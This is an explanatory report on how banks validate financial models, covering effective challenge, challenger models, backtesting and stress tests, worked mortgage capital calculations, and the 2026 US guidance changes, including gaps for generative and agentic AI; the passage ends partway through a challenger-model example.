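# Effective challenge, challenger models and reverse stress testing in bank model risk management

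## What are financial models, and why do banks check them?

A financial model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the price of a bond, the loss on a portfolio or the probability that a borrower will default. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and at what rate, value what they own, measure their risks and work out how much capital they need. Some estimates are wrong, and people sometimes use good estimates for purposes they do not suit. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused estimates.

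Banks and their supervisors have developed several practices to limit that risk. Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by objective, competent people with enough influence to get it changed. A challenger model is a second model that estimates the same quantity as the model in use, so that analysts can compare the results. In a reverse stress test, analysts start with a bad outcome, often the bank's failure, and look for scenarios that would cause it.

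### One mortgage portfolio

Suppose a bank holds 5,000 home loans of $200,000 each, or $1 billion in total. (The bank is invented, but the rules and risk weights below are real.) Depositors and other lenders supplied $985 million, and the bank's owners supplied $15 million. The owners' stake is the bank's capital, which equals the value of its assets minus its debts. If the loans lose $10 million in value, the capital absorbs the loss and the depositors lose nothing. A loss of more than $15 million leaves the bank insolvent. Governments insure deposits and lend to banks in emergencies, so they want private money to take losses before the public does (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026).

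The bank's developers build a model from records of past loans. It estimates each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and the average is 0.5%, or 25 defaults a year. The developers also estimate the loss given default, the share of a loan the bank doesn't recover after a default, at 25%. Multiplying the average default probability by the loss given default and by $1 billion gives an expected loss of $1.25 million a year, so the bank adds about an eighth of a percentage point to its interest rate to cover it.

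The same two estimates can also determine the bank's required capital. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets, so they multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The standard US weight for most first mortgages is 50%, so the $1 billion would count as $500 million. But some large banks compute the weights from their own estimates. This method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body whose standards national regulators write into their own rules.

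The formula in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (for "internal ratings-based") uses the mortgage portfolio's average default rate of 0.5% to compute the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. That share is about 6.7%. Subtracting the 0.5% that the bank already expects and multiplying the rest by the 25% loss given default gives an unexpected loss of 1.56% of the portfolio, or $15.6 million. Multiplying this by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum for total capital, gives risk-weighted assets of $194.9 million. The risk weight is therefore 19.49%, the figure that the Basel Committee printed in an illustrative table with an earlier version of its rules. The formula is itself a model, for which banks supply the two estimates and the committee fixed the assumption about how strongly borrowers default together.

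Supervisors then look at the CET1 ratio, which is the bank's highest-quality capital (mostly common stock and retained profits) divided by its risk-weighted assets. This bank's ratio is $15 million divided by $194.9 million, or 7.7%. The minimum in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* is 4.5%, and a buffer adds another 2.5%, so the bank exceeds the combined 7%.

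Now suppose the true probability of default is 2%. Perhaps the developers' records came from years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell the house and repay the loan. The table shows the bank's position under three estimates, with the same loans and the same $15 million.

| Probability of default | Expected loss per year | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 needed at 7% | CET1 ratio |
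|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.25 million | 19.49% | $194.9 million | $13.6 million | 7.7% |
| 1% | $2.5 million | 31.33% | $313.3 million | $21.9 million | 4.8% |
| 2% | $5 million | 48.85% | $488.5 million | $34.2 million | 3.1% |

A US bank with a capital ratio of 3.1% counts as undercapitalized. It would have to stop paying dividends and, within 45 days, send its regulator a plan for restoring its capital. This bank does neither, because it still reports a ratio of 7.7%. It also charges borrowers enough to cover only $1.25 million of losses a year, when it should expect $5 million. The same wrong number has left it with too little income to cover ordinary losses and too little capital to absorb unusually large ones.

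### Ways of finding the error

The simplest check is backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. If the model forecast 25 defaults in a year and 100 occurred, the comparison would show that it is flawed. But if house prices keep rising, defaults may stay near 25 and the flawed model will pass. The Congressional Research Service notes that errors in risk weights can last for years, since losses often appear only in a downturn. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stressed the value of checking models in calm periods, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic.

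Trading desks get evidence about their models faster. Suppose the bank also trades mortgage bonds and measures the risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. A one-day 99% VaR of $2 million means the desk should lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in 100. Each such day is called an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), US banks subject to the market-risk rule count their exceptions over the past 250 business days, and the count helps set a multiplier on their required capital. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average over that period. The Basel Committee puts a model with four or fewer in a green zone, where the results do not by themselves suggest a problem.

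Even 250 observations leave considerable doubt about a model's accuracy. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, and the days are independent, the model still has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone in a given year, while a perfectly accurate model has an 11% chance of falling outside it. The count of exceptions also doesn't show how far the losses exceeded $2 million.

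A stress test calculates the losses that a given adverse scenario would cause. Suppose house prices fall by a quarter, 6% of the bank's borrowers default, and the bank loses 35% of each defaulted loan because the houses now sell for less. The bank loses $21 million, more than its $15 million of capital. The Federal Reserve runs such tests on large US banks, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital those banks must hold. Its 2026 scenario is a severe global recession with heavy stress in real estate and corporate debt. A stress test still needs a model to estimate that a fall in house prices would make 6% of borrowers default, and that model can also be wrong.

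Validation is the wider work of checking whether a model is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. Someone validating the mortgage model might notice that the data contain no downturn, add older records and estimate a default probability of 1%. If somebody with authority acted on the finding, the CET1 needed would rise from $13.6 million to $21.9 million.

### A wrong model and a wrong use

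The Federal Reserve and OCC traced model risk to two main sources. One is error in the model itself, which can enter at any stage from the choice of theory to the computer code. The mortgage model whose data included no downturn is an example.

The other is a sound model used where it doesn't apply. For example, the mortgage model might be accurate for borrowers with documented incomes and large down payments, but the bank then starts lending to people who state their incomes without proof and runs the same formula on them. The code has no bugs, the original data were fine, and the model still passes every test on the old portfolio. Banks do this deliberately when they extend a model to a new product, and without noticing when markets or customers change but the model doesn't.

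Managers can misuse a number by misreading it. The OCC observed in *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin on validation, that decision makers often mistake a model's estimate of risk for the worst case. A manager who treats the $2 million VaR as a ceiling on daily losses makes this mistake, even if the model is accurate. The OCC had seen several banks suffer serious harm from wrong estimates or from reading too much into a model's results, and many more avoid large losses only by luck.

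The distinction between error and misuse matters mostly because it affects who can catch the problem. A good statistician can find a coding error or a gap in the data by examining the code and data alone, but finding a misuse takes someone who knows how loan officers have been using the output. Some failures could be called either. For example, a model fitted to years of rising house prices may have described those years correctly and still failed later.

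### Who does what

Developers build the model, test it and document it. Users are the business units that lend or trade on its results, and they are generally responsible for the risk it creates. They see the model at work every day, which makes them useful critics, but their criticism is one-sided. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. For example, a loan officer has little reason to question a model that makes their loans look safe and therefore cheap to fund.

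Validators are there to raise the complaints that others don't. Ideally they neither built the model nor use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. Internal auditors then check that the validation was done on time and that the validators had the skill, standing and incentive to report bad news. The auditors don't validate the model themselves, and they report to the board of directors.

Supervisors examine banks from the outside. In the United States they are the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Under the Basel rules, a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its own models to set its capital requirement. Small banks often lack the staff for so many separate roles. The OCC accepted this in 2000 and told banks without an independent reviewer to have senior management formally approve any model used for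 pricing or for compliance with risk limits.

### Why a bank may prefer a low estimate

Suppose the mortgage portfolio earns $3 million a year after costs. If the bank's own staff estimate a default probability of 0.5%, the portfolio needs $13.6 million of capital, and the owners make 22% on their money. If they estimate 2%, it needs $34.2 million, and the owners make about 9%, before counting the interest the bank saves by borrowing less.

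Economists disagree about how costly capital is, but banks often complain that their requirements are too high. Insured depositors have little reason to insist on more capital, because they lose little or nothing if the bank fails. Banks do have some reason to avoid underestimating risk, since owners lose their stake in a failure and underpriced loans eventually lose money. But the extra return from holding less capital comes this year, when the next downturn may still be a long way off.

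The estimate can drift down without anyone lying. Developers make many defensible choices, such as which years of data to include or how to count a borrower who missed three payments and then caught up. A team that rechecks every unwelcome result and accepts every welcome one will end up with a low estimate. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. The OCC warned in 2000 that modest changes to an assumption about interest-rate volatility can hide trading losses or a breach of a risk limit, and that senior managers will generally not see them.

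Regulators have responded in part by relying less on the models. Under the Basel output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the mortgage portfolio were the whole bank, and its standard weight were 50%, the floor would be $362.5 million, compared with $194.9 million under the bank's own model. The US leverage ratio does not depend on risk. It requires capital (defined slightly more broadly than CET1) of at least 4% of total assets. For the invented bank that means $40 million, so the bank would have been in breach from the start, regardless of its model's results. The rule is crude, and when it is the binding requirement, a bank needs the same capital for safe assets as for risky ones and so has less reason to hold the safe ones.

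The nine largest US banks must currently calculate their capital with both the standard weights and the model-based method. In March 2026, US regulators proposed ending this double calculation and cutting back the use of banks' internal models, while keeping them for market risk, the risk that the prices of a bank's holdings will change.

### A short timeline

The OCC issued its bulletin on model validation on May 30, 2000. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, highly rated mortgage securities suffered unexpectedly large losses, and 489 US banks failed between 2008 and 2013. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their joint guidance, which made effective challenge a guiding principle. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

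On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now limits the term "model" to complex methods, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and excludes generative AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.

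AI safety researchers might study this record because some of their proposals depend on a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Banks have spent decades trying to get independent people to find the errors in models that others wanted to believe.

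## What does effective challenge ask of a validator?

In 2011 guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC made effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence. A validator needs a reason to look for faults, enough knowledge to recognize them and enough power to get the model changed, because finding a fault in the mortgage model achieves little if nobody fixes it.

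### Incentives, competence and influence

Banks create the incentive partly by keeping validators apart from the people who build and use the model. The agencies treated this independence as a means to an end, and they also wanted banks to base validators' pay and performance reviews on the quality of their validations and on how critical and unbiased those validations were. If a validator's bonus depended on the mortgage division's profits, arguing for a higher estimated default probability would reduce that bonus, because the division would need more capital.

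Validation doesn't have to be completely separate from development. Developers often know best how to run a given test, and the agencies let them do some validation work if an independent person reviews it critically and adds more tests. They said examiners should judge independence by what people do, such as the problems they identify and how managers respond.

Competence means knowing the business as well as the statistics. A validator who doesn't know lending may miss a misuse of the model, and one who knows little statistics may have to take the developer's word for how it works. The agencies called the developer an important source of information but said a validator can't rely on the developer alone. In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC named the use of statistical methods by untrained people as one of the largest sources of model error. A bank that hires consultants still needs someone inside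 the bank to understand and evaluate their results.

Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. Validators should be able to challenge developers, take unresolved problems to a higher level and, through the bank's risk-control staff, restrict a model's use. Without that power, the bank can ignore their report and keep lending based on the old numbers. The agencies suggested testing influence by looking for actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. If hundreds of validations have led to no changes, either the bank's models are unusually good or it is ignoring its validators.

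Model users rarely question a result that favors them, and they concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. They may also conclude that a model is safe because decisions based on it have been profitable so far.

One-sided complaints can make a model worse. Suppose the mortgage model rates 100 loans too risky and 100 too safe, so the errors roughly cancel out across the portfolio. Loan officers protest about the loans rated too risky and get 80 of them corrected, and nobody protests about the others. The model now makes 120 errors instead of 200, but 100 of them understate the risk, so the errors no longer cancel out. This is why the agencies told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

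### One credit model, step by step

The 2011 guidance divides validation into evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. The invented bank's mortgage model can go through all three. Suppose it estimates each borrower's probability of default from credit score, income and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt divided by the house's current value.

The validator starts with the developers' documents, checking why they chose these inputs, what published research supports the choice, what alternatives they rejected, and whether the data resemble the loans the bank makes now. In this case, the validator finds that the records come from years of rising house prices, and that almost no borrower in them owed more than the house was worth.

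Sensitivity tests show how much this matters. A typical borrower owes $200,000 on a house worth $250,000, a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, and the model estimates a 0.5% probability of default. Suppose each extra percentage point of loan-to-value multiplies the model's odds of default by 1.01. If house prices fall by 30%, the house is worth $175,000 and the ratio rises to about 114%. The odds rise by a factor of 1.01^34.3, or about 1.41, so the estimated probability rises to only 0.7%.

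The model forecasts only 10 more defaults among 5,000 borrowers who can no longer repay their loans by selling their houses if they lose their jobs. That increase is suspiciously small, and the developers' data contained too few such borrowers to show what they do. The agencies also recommended changing several inputs at once, because a fall in house prices and a loss of income may do more damage together than a model would predict from their separate effects.

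They also recommended testing extreme inputs to find out where a model stops working. Suppose a validator enters a credit score of 999, which is outside the usual range of 300 to 850, and the model returns a tiny probability of default. If the bank's computer system records missing scores as 999, the model has been rating borrowers with missing scores as the bank's safest customers.

Process checks, which are part of ongoing monitoring, trace the data from the loan files through the code to the final report to find this kind of problem. The OCC recommended in 2000 that auditors compare a model's inputs with the bank's general ledger. If the ledger shows $1 billion of mortgages and the input file adds up to $960 million, 200 loans are missing. For simple models, the OCC also suggested that someone independently build an identical one. If the two models' results agree exactly, a coding mistake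 is unlikely, because both would have to contain the same one. They could still share a bad theory, since the second model copies the first one's design. For complex models, a specialist can proofread the code line by line, which the OCC thought would find most errors but not all.

Monitoring continues after the bank starts using the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC included two checks in this monitoring: comparing the model with a challenger model and counting overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or change the model's result. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

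Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose that 31 borrowers default in the model's first year, against a forecast of 25. If the model is correct and borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults would fall between 16 and 35 about 95% of the time, so 31 is no reason to reject the model. The validator also sorts the loans into five groups of 1,000, from the safest to the riskiest by the model's estimate, and counts 1, 3, 5, 8 and 14 defaults, so the model ranks borrowers well. Neither test shows how the model would perform in a year of falling house prices. The agencies warned that every test has weaknesses and asked for a range of tests.

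The validator now has to recommend a decision. The bank can approve a model whose faults are minor. If the faults are significant, the agencies said, the bank should forbid the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until someone fixes the faults. If the developers can't fix them within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. For the mortgage model, a sensible restriction would be to let loan officers use it to rank applicants but not let the bank use it to set capital. Simply adding a safety margin could mislead. Raising the estimate by half, to 0.75%, would look cautious, but the true figure might be 1% or 2%. The agencies similarly warned that picking an extreme value from a distribution may not be cautious if the distribution itself is wrong.

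Suppose the developers then add older records that include a downturn, and the new version forecasts 50 defaults a year. The agencies recommended testing the old and new versions against the same outcomes and reconsidering the new one if it does no better. In a calm year with 31 defaults, the old forecast of 25 is much closer than the new forecast of 50. A bank that relied on this comparison alone would keep the model that fails in a downturn. Someone has to argue that the old model was built without downturn data, even though the most recent results favor it, and that takes the competence and influence described above.

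### Using a model before validation is finished

Sometimes a bank can't complete the tests in time, for example because a new type of loan has no default history. In 2011 the agencies allowed banks to use a model in such cases if they documented the gap, told users and senior managers about it, and limited the risk in other ways, such as capping lending. Risk-control staff could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual procedures, with deadlines for finishing the work and limits on the model's use.

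The danger is that temporary permission becomes permanent. Once a division has made money with a model, withdrawing it is much harder than refusing it at the start. JPMorgan had trouble of this kind in 2012, when it put a VaR model into use before its staff had made the promised repairs.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, loosened the exception that lets banks use a model before validating it. Validation should still generally come first, but the guidance now gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to go ahead without it. The main reason in the 2011 text was a lack of data, which limits what the validator can do, whereas urgency usually comes from the people who want to use the model. The 2026 text still advises telling people about the model's limitations and considering controls such as closer monitoring.

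### From 2000 to 2026

The OCC's 2000 bulletin was narrower than the 2011 guidance but in some ways stricter. It described as best practice a policy of keeping models out of use until independent reviewers had documented their tests and internal auditors had confirmed the approval. The OCC warned that a small change to an assumption can hide trading losses, so it wanted independent review of every change. It also suggested allowing changes only at set times and storing copies of the code, so that reviewers could trace how the assumptions had changed.

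The 2011 guidance extended this from validation to the whole management of models. The 2026 guidance is shorter and leaves more to each bank.

| | OCC, 2000 | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the model | People as independent as practicable from its builders | People with incentives, competence and influence | Experts with sufficient independence, standing and influence |
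| Pay and reporting lines | No detail | Pay linked to the quality of validation; reporting lines that give validators influence | Nothing on pay; a brief mention of conflicts between reporting lines |
| Before first use | Documented tests and formal approval | Validation in line with the risk; other controls if data are lacking | Validation in general, with an exception for urgent business needs |
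| Later review | Independent review of all changes | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Main audience | All national banks | All banks under the two agencies, with less expected of small ones | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

The 2026 text keeps effective challenge but replaces "incentives" with "sufficient independence" in its definition. In 2011 the agencies valued independence because it helped give validators the right incentives. But a validator can sit in a separate department and still know that the bank promotes people who approve models quickly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now put the rigor of a review above the organizational structure around it. This is reasonable up to a point, since an independent department can do poor work, but outsiders can check an organization chart much more easily than rigor.

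The warning about users is also gone, replaced by remarks on how constructive engagement with them improves a model. That is true when users complain, but it doesn't address problems they have no reason to complain about.

Under the 2026 guidance, banks also sort models more explicitly by importance. A bank considers how uncertain and complex a model is, how large a portfolio depends on it and what purpose it serves. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may just keep it on a list and watch for changes. This could improve validation if it frees skilled people to work on the models that matter most. But the bank's first judgment about a model, which determines how much scrutiny the model gets, is made before anyone has examined it closely.

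### How binding is the guidance?

None of these three texts is a law, but some separate rules do bind banks. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that the capital regulations for banks using their own risk estimates explicitly require validation. For most other models, banks had only the guidance and their examiners' interpretation of it.

That could still put a lot of pressure on banks. Examiners see confidential records and can criticize a bank's management, so few banks want to dispute guidance with them. *If It Walks Like a Duck*, an article from the law firm Hunton, argues that the agencies treated such guidance as if it had the force of regulation while avoiding the public comment and cost-benefit analysis that regulations need. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019)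 that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law defines rules broadly and lets Congress vote down new ones. The opinion therefore settled that Congress could review SR 11-7, but left open whether a bank broke the law by ignoring it.

The agencies now state that failure to follow SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism. This principle comes from their existing regulations on the role of guidance, but it now appears prominently on the second page. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still object to a dangerous model, but must show the danger or the violation instead of pointing to a missing annual review.

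In its news release on the change, the OCC (2026) said it aimed to reduce unnecessary burden and make examination more risk-based. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, also emphasizes flexibility. Flexibility makes sense at a small bank, where a yearly review of a simple, stable model may find nothing and take up the time of the only person able to do it. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

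The best argument against the change is that it weakens validators' influence. A validator in dispute with a profitable division could once say that the examiners would object if the bank went ahead. That argument is weaker now, so the validator has to persuade managers on the merits, and those managers may want the model themselves. The change may save some paperwork and do no harm at a bank whose executives want to hear bad news, but the loss of influence could be serious at a bank that listened to its validators only because of the examiners. Such a bank is also the most likely to need its validators. No US downturn has tested the new arrangement yet.

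The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned that the policies could hinder oversight as AI raises new risks.

### The gap for AI

SR 26-2 still covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applicants. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly.

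The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* partly supports this decision, arguing that the 2011 framework was built for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing careful use of them. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, also welcomed the new room for innovation. But the opinion piece objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. When several AI agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread through a chain that nobody has validated as a whole. The piece cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only 21% of companies had a mature system for governing such agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that banks remain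 responsible for the risk whether or not the guidance covers it. The agencies agree, since SR 26-2 leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for whatever falls outside it.

Validating these systems is hard in any case. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report that listed validation among the problems of advanced AI, with the industry's methods still developing. In April the OCC said the three agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have issued the request by early December. Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks directly. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said regulators wanted to understand how banks use the technology and were not yet telling them what to do.

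State officials have moved faster. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Later that month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described attorneys general who wanted Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

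The main federal step so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners dated November 4. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC suggested that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, tighter limits on what the system can do alone and more direct human oversight. It based the level of risk on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-following program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would count the simple program as a model only if it were based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

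The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence partly addresses the complaint that nothing replaced the old guidance, but it puts no new obligations on banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt how often they validate the systems and how independent the validators are, for instance because a supplier keeps updating the model.

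### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in May 2023 as SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to set capital. The authority expects independent and effective challenge of a model's development and use. It also expects each bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, which makes it less likely that departments will pass around an unwelcome validation report without anyone acting on it.

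Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. SS1/23 and E-23, like the US texts, set out supervisors' expectations and are not statutes.

### Critical analysis or a search for failure?

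The 2011 US guidance describes effective challenge as "critical analysis", and a validator can do that thoroughly without ever searching for a model's worst failure. People outside banking sometimes describe it as a requirement that banks try to break their own models, which overstates the task. "Requirement" is also too strong a word for US guidance, especially since April 2026.

In the mortgage example, a validator might test falls in house prices of 10%, 20% and 30%, write up the results and stop. Someone whose job was to break the model would keep going, perhaps searching thousands of combinations of borrower, loan and local economy for the group whose risk the model understates most. They might find that this group is recent loans with small down payments to people with unverified incomes. They would count the search as a success if the model failed. In 2000, the OCC described a validator's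 task in almost the opposite way, as documenting the tests and "the reasons for concluding that the model is valid."

In parts of the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC came closer to asking for a search for failure. They asked banks to test models with extreme inputs and to identify the conditions under which models become unreliable. But they let banks choose the tests, so a validator who tries a reasonable set and finds nothing has done what they asked. The development and validation sections of SR 26-2 do not mention extreme inputs or sensitivity analysis.

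A validator has to judge which of a model's failures are plausible and would change a decision. Finding a failure is not enough, because every model simplifies and a determined critic can always break one. The mortgage model would surely fail if house prices fell by 95%, but the bank would learn little from that because the bank itself would fail too. Judging which failures matter takes someone who understands the bank's lending as well as the model's equations.

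## What can a challenger model reveal?

A validator can compare a model with a challenger to find where the model might fail. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC called this benchmarking and included comparisons with outside data as well as outside models. For example, a bank might compare its default estimates with those of a software vendor or with the default rates that credit bureaus record. The comparison won't reveal an error that both the model and the challenger contain, so what the bank can learn depends on how the two differ.

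### Four kinds of comparison

An independent rebuild, like the one described earlier for simple models, changes only the code, so any difference in the results points to a coding mistake or a gap in the developers' documents. In 2000, the OCC suggested that if a full rebuild is too expensive, a bank can do a trial run of an existing, well-tested model with the same inputs and theory. The OCC also told banks to test purchased software, because banks that did so often found material errors in it. But a rebuild can't catch bad data. If the input file leaves out 200 mortgages, as in the earlier example, both programs calculate the same expected loss, and it is too low.

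A slower, more accurate model exposes errors that come from shortcuts. Traders need prices quickly, so they use models that approximate. Suppose the bank values a mortgage bond by simulating 500 possible paths for interest rates, since borrowers tend to repay early when rates fall. A validator then simulates 500,000 paths overnight. The quick model prices the bond at $101.20 per $100 of face value and the slow one at $100.40, so the shortcut overstates the value of a $50 million holding by about $400,000. Here the validator has good reason to trust the slow model over the quick one. But if both models misjudge how borrowers respond to falling rates, both prices are wrong and comparing them won't reveal the error.

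A challenger model built on different theory or data can expose a wrong assumption, a missing variable or an unrepresentative sample. For the mortgage model, a validator could fit the same formula to loans from a region where house prices fell. Economists later re-estimated the official mortgage model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, on newer data. Supervisors make a related comparison by asking many banks to estimate the risk of the same portfolio. The OCC also recommended comparing a model with market prices, which it called the "True Model". Market prices can also misstate risk, as they did for highly rated mortgage securities before 2007.

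The remaining comparison is to run a rival model alongside the current one. The bank keeps using its current model while the rival makes forecasts for the same loans, and after a year or two the validator checks both against what happened. This can show that the current model no longer suits the bank's customers. But the worse model can still look better after a calm year, as with the forecasts of 25 and 50 defaults above.

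The bank also sees outcomes only for loans it made. Suppose 1,000 people apply, each model would approve 800 of them, and they agree on 740 approvals. The bank will learn what happened to the 60 applicants whom only the current model approved, but not to the 60 whom only the challenger would have approved. If the challenger's main advantage is finding good borrowers whom the current model rejects, the bank can't see this in the parallel run unless it lends to some of them as an experiment.

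### Tracing a difference

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to investigate discrepancies between models and decide whether they were within the expected range, given how the models differ. To investigate a discrepancy, a validator can remove the differences between the two models one at a time and see how much the discrepancy shrinks.

Suppose the mortgage model estimates an average default probability of 0.5% and a challenger estimates 0.8%. The validator notices that the challenger counts a borrower as defaulting after 60 days of missed payments, while the bank waits 90 days. Using 90 days in both lowers the challenger's estimate to 0.65%. Removing the challenger's older records, which include a downturn, lowers it to 0.55%. The last 0.05 points come from the different formulas. (The split can depend on the order of the steps, so a careful validator tries more than one order.)

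The validator now knows why the models differ, but not which is right. The difference in definitions is harmless once everyone knows about it. The 0.1 points from the older records could mean that the bank's model ignores downturns, or that the challenger relies on loans made under standards the bank abandoned long ago. Someone has to judge how relevant those records are. The OCC acknowledged in 2000 that deciding whether a discrepancy comes from a processing error or a difference in inputs is subjective, unless the discrepancy is glaring.

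That allows the incentives described earlier to influence how developers respond, because those who dislike a challenger's estimate can always find something wrong with it. A challenger helps only if someone has the standing to insist that the developers answer it.

### Why agreement can mislead

In 2013 the Federal Reserve wrote that bank holding companies can gain "greater comfort" from challenger models, since the strengths of one approach may make up for the weaknesses of another. The 2011 guidance was more cautious, counting a close match between a model and its challenger as evidence in the model's favor but warning against "a false degree of comfort."

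Let e₁ and e₂ be two models' errors, as percentages of the true value. Suppose each error averages zero and has standard deviation s, which measures its typical size, and that the two errors have correlation r. The variance of e₁ − e₂ is s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r), so its standard deviation is s√(2(1 − r)). Subtracting one model's estimate from the other's cancels both the true value and any error the models share.

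The table uses s = 20%. Its last column shows the typical error of the two models' average, which is s√((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation of errors | Typical gap between the models | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% | 19.5% |
| 0.99 | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 20.0% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the models typically differ by about 9% while each is typically off by 20%, and averaging them barely reduces the error. At a correlation of 1 they always agree, so comparing them reveals nothing.

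If the validator already knows s and r, an unusually small gap should not reassure them. The covariance of e₁ − e₂ with e₁ + e₂ is s² − s² = 0, so the gap is uncorrelated with the error of the average. If the errors are jointly normal, the gap carries no information about that error.

Validators rarely know the size of the models' errors (s) or their correlation (r), so agreement is some evidence of accuracy, because it makes large independent errors unlikely. But a typical gap of 8.9% could come from two models with 20% errors and a correlation of 0.9, or from two models with independent errors of only 6.3%. A validator can't tell from the gap alone which pair the bank has. Past errors give some idea of the correlation, but if they all come from calm years, they may understate how often the models would fail together in a downturn.

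Errors become correlated when models share data, assumptions or a supplier, or when their developers learned the same methods. Two mortgage models fitted to the same years of rising house prices might both estimate 0.5% when the truth is 2%. Building a more unusual challenger lowers the correlation, but an unusual model may also be a bad one. Suppose the challenger's typical error is 40%, the main model's is 20%, and the correlation is 0.2. The typical gap between their estimates is then 41%, mostly because of the challenger's error. Managers who see many such gaps will learn to ignore them, which is a good reason for the 2011 guidance to call for rigorous benchmarks.

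The current guidance, SR 26-2, briefly mentions benchmarking as one option for checking a model's design and no longer includes the warning about false comfort. In a separate passage on total model risk, the Federal Reserve and OCC still recommend considering whether several models share assumptions, data or methods.

### A new type of borrower

Suppose the bank uses logistic regression, in which each extra unit of an input multiplies the odds of default by a fixed factor. One input is the share of income that a borrower spends on debt payments. The challenger uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts borrowers into groups with a few yes-or-no questions. The developers fit both models to the same past loans, whose borrowers spent between 15% and 40% of their income on debt payments. For the 5,000 current borrowers, the bank's model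 forecasts 25 defaults and the challenger forecasts 26.

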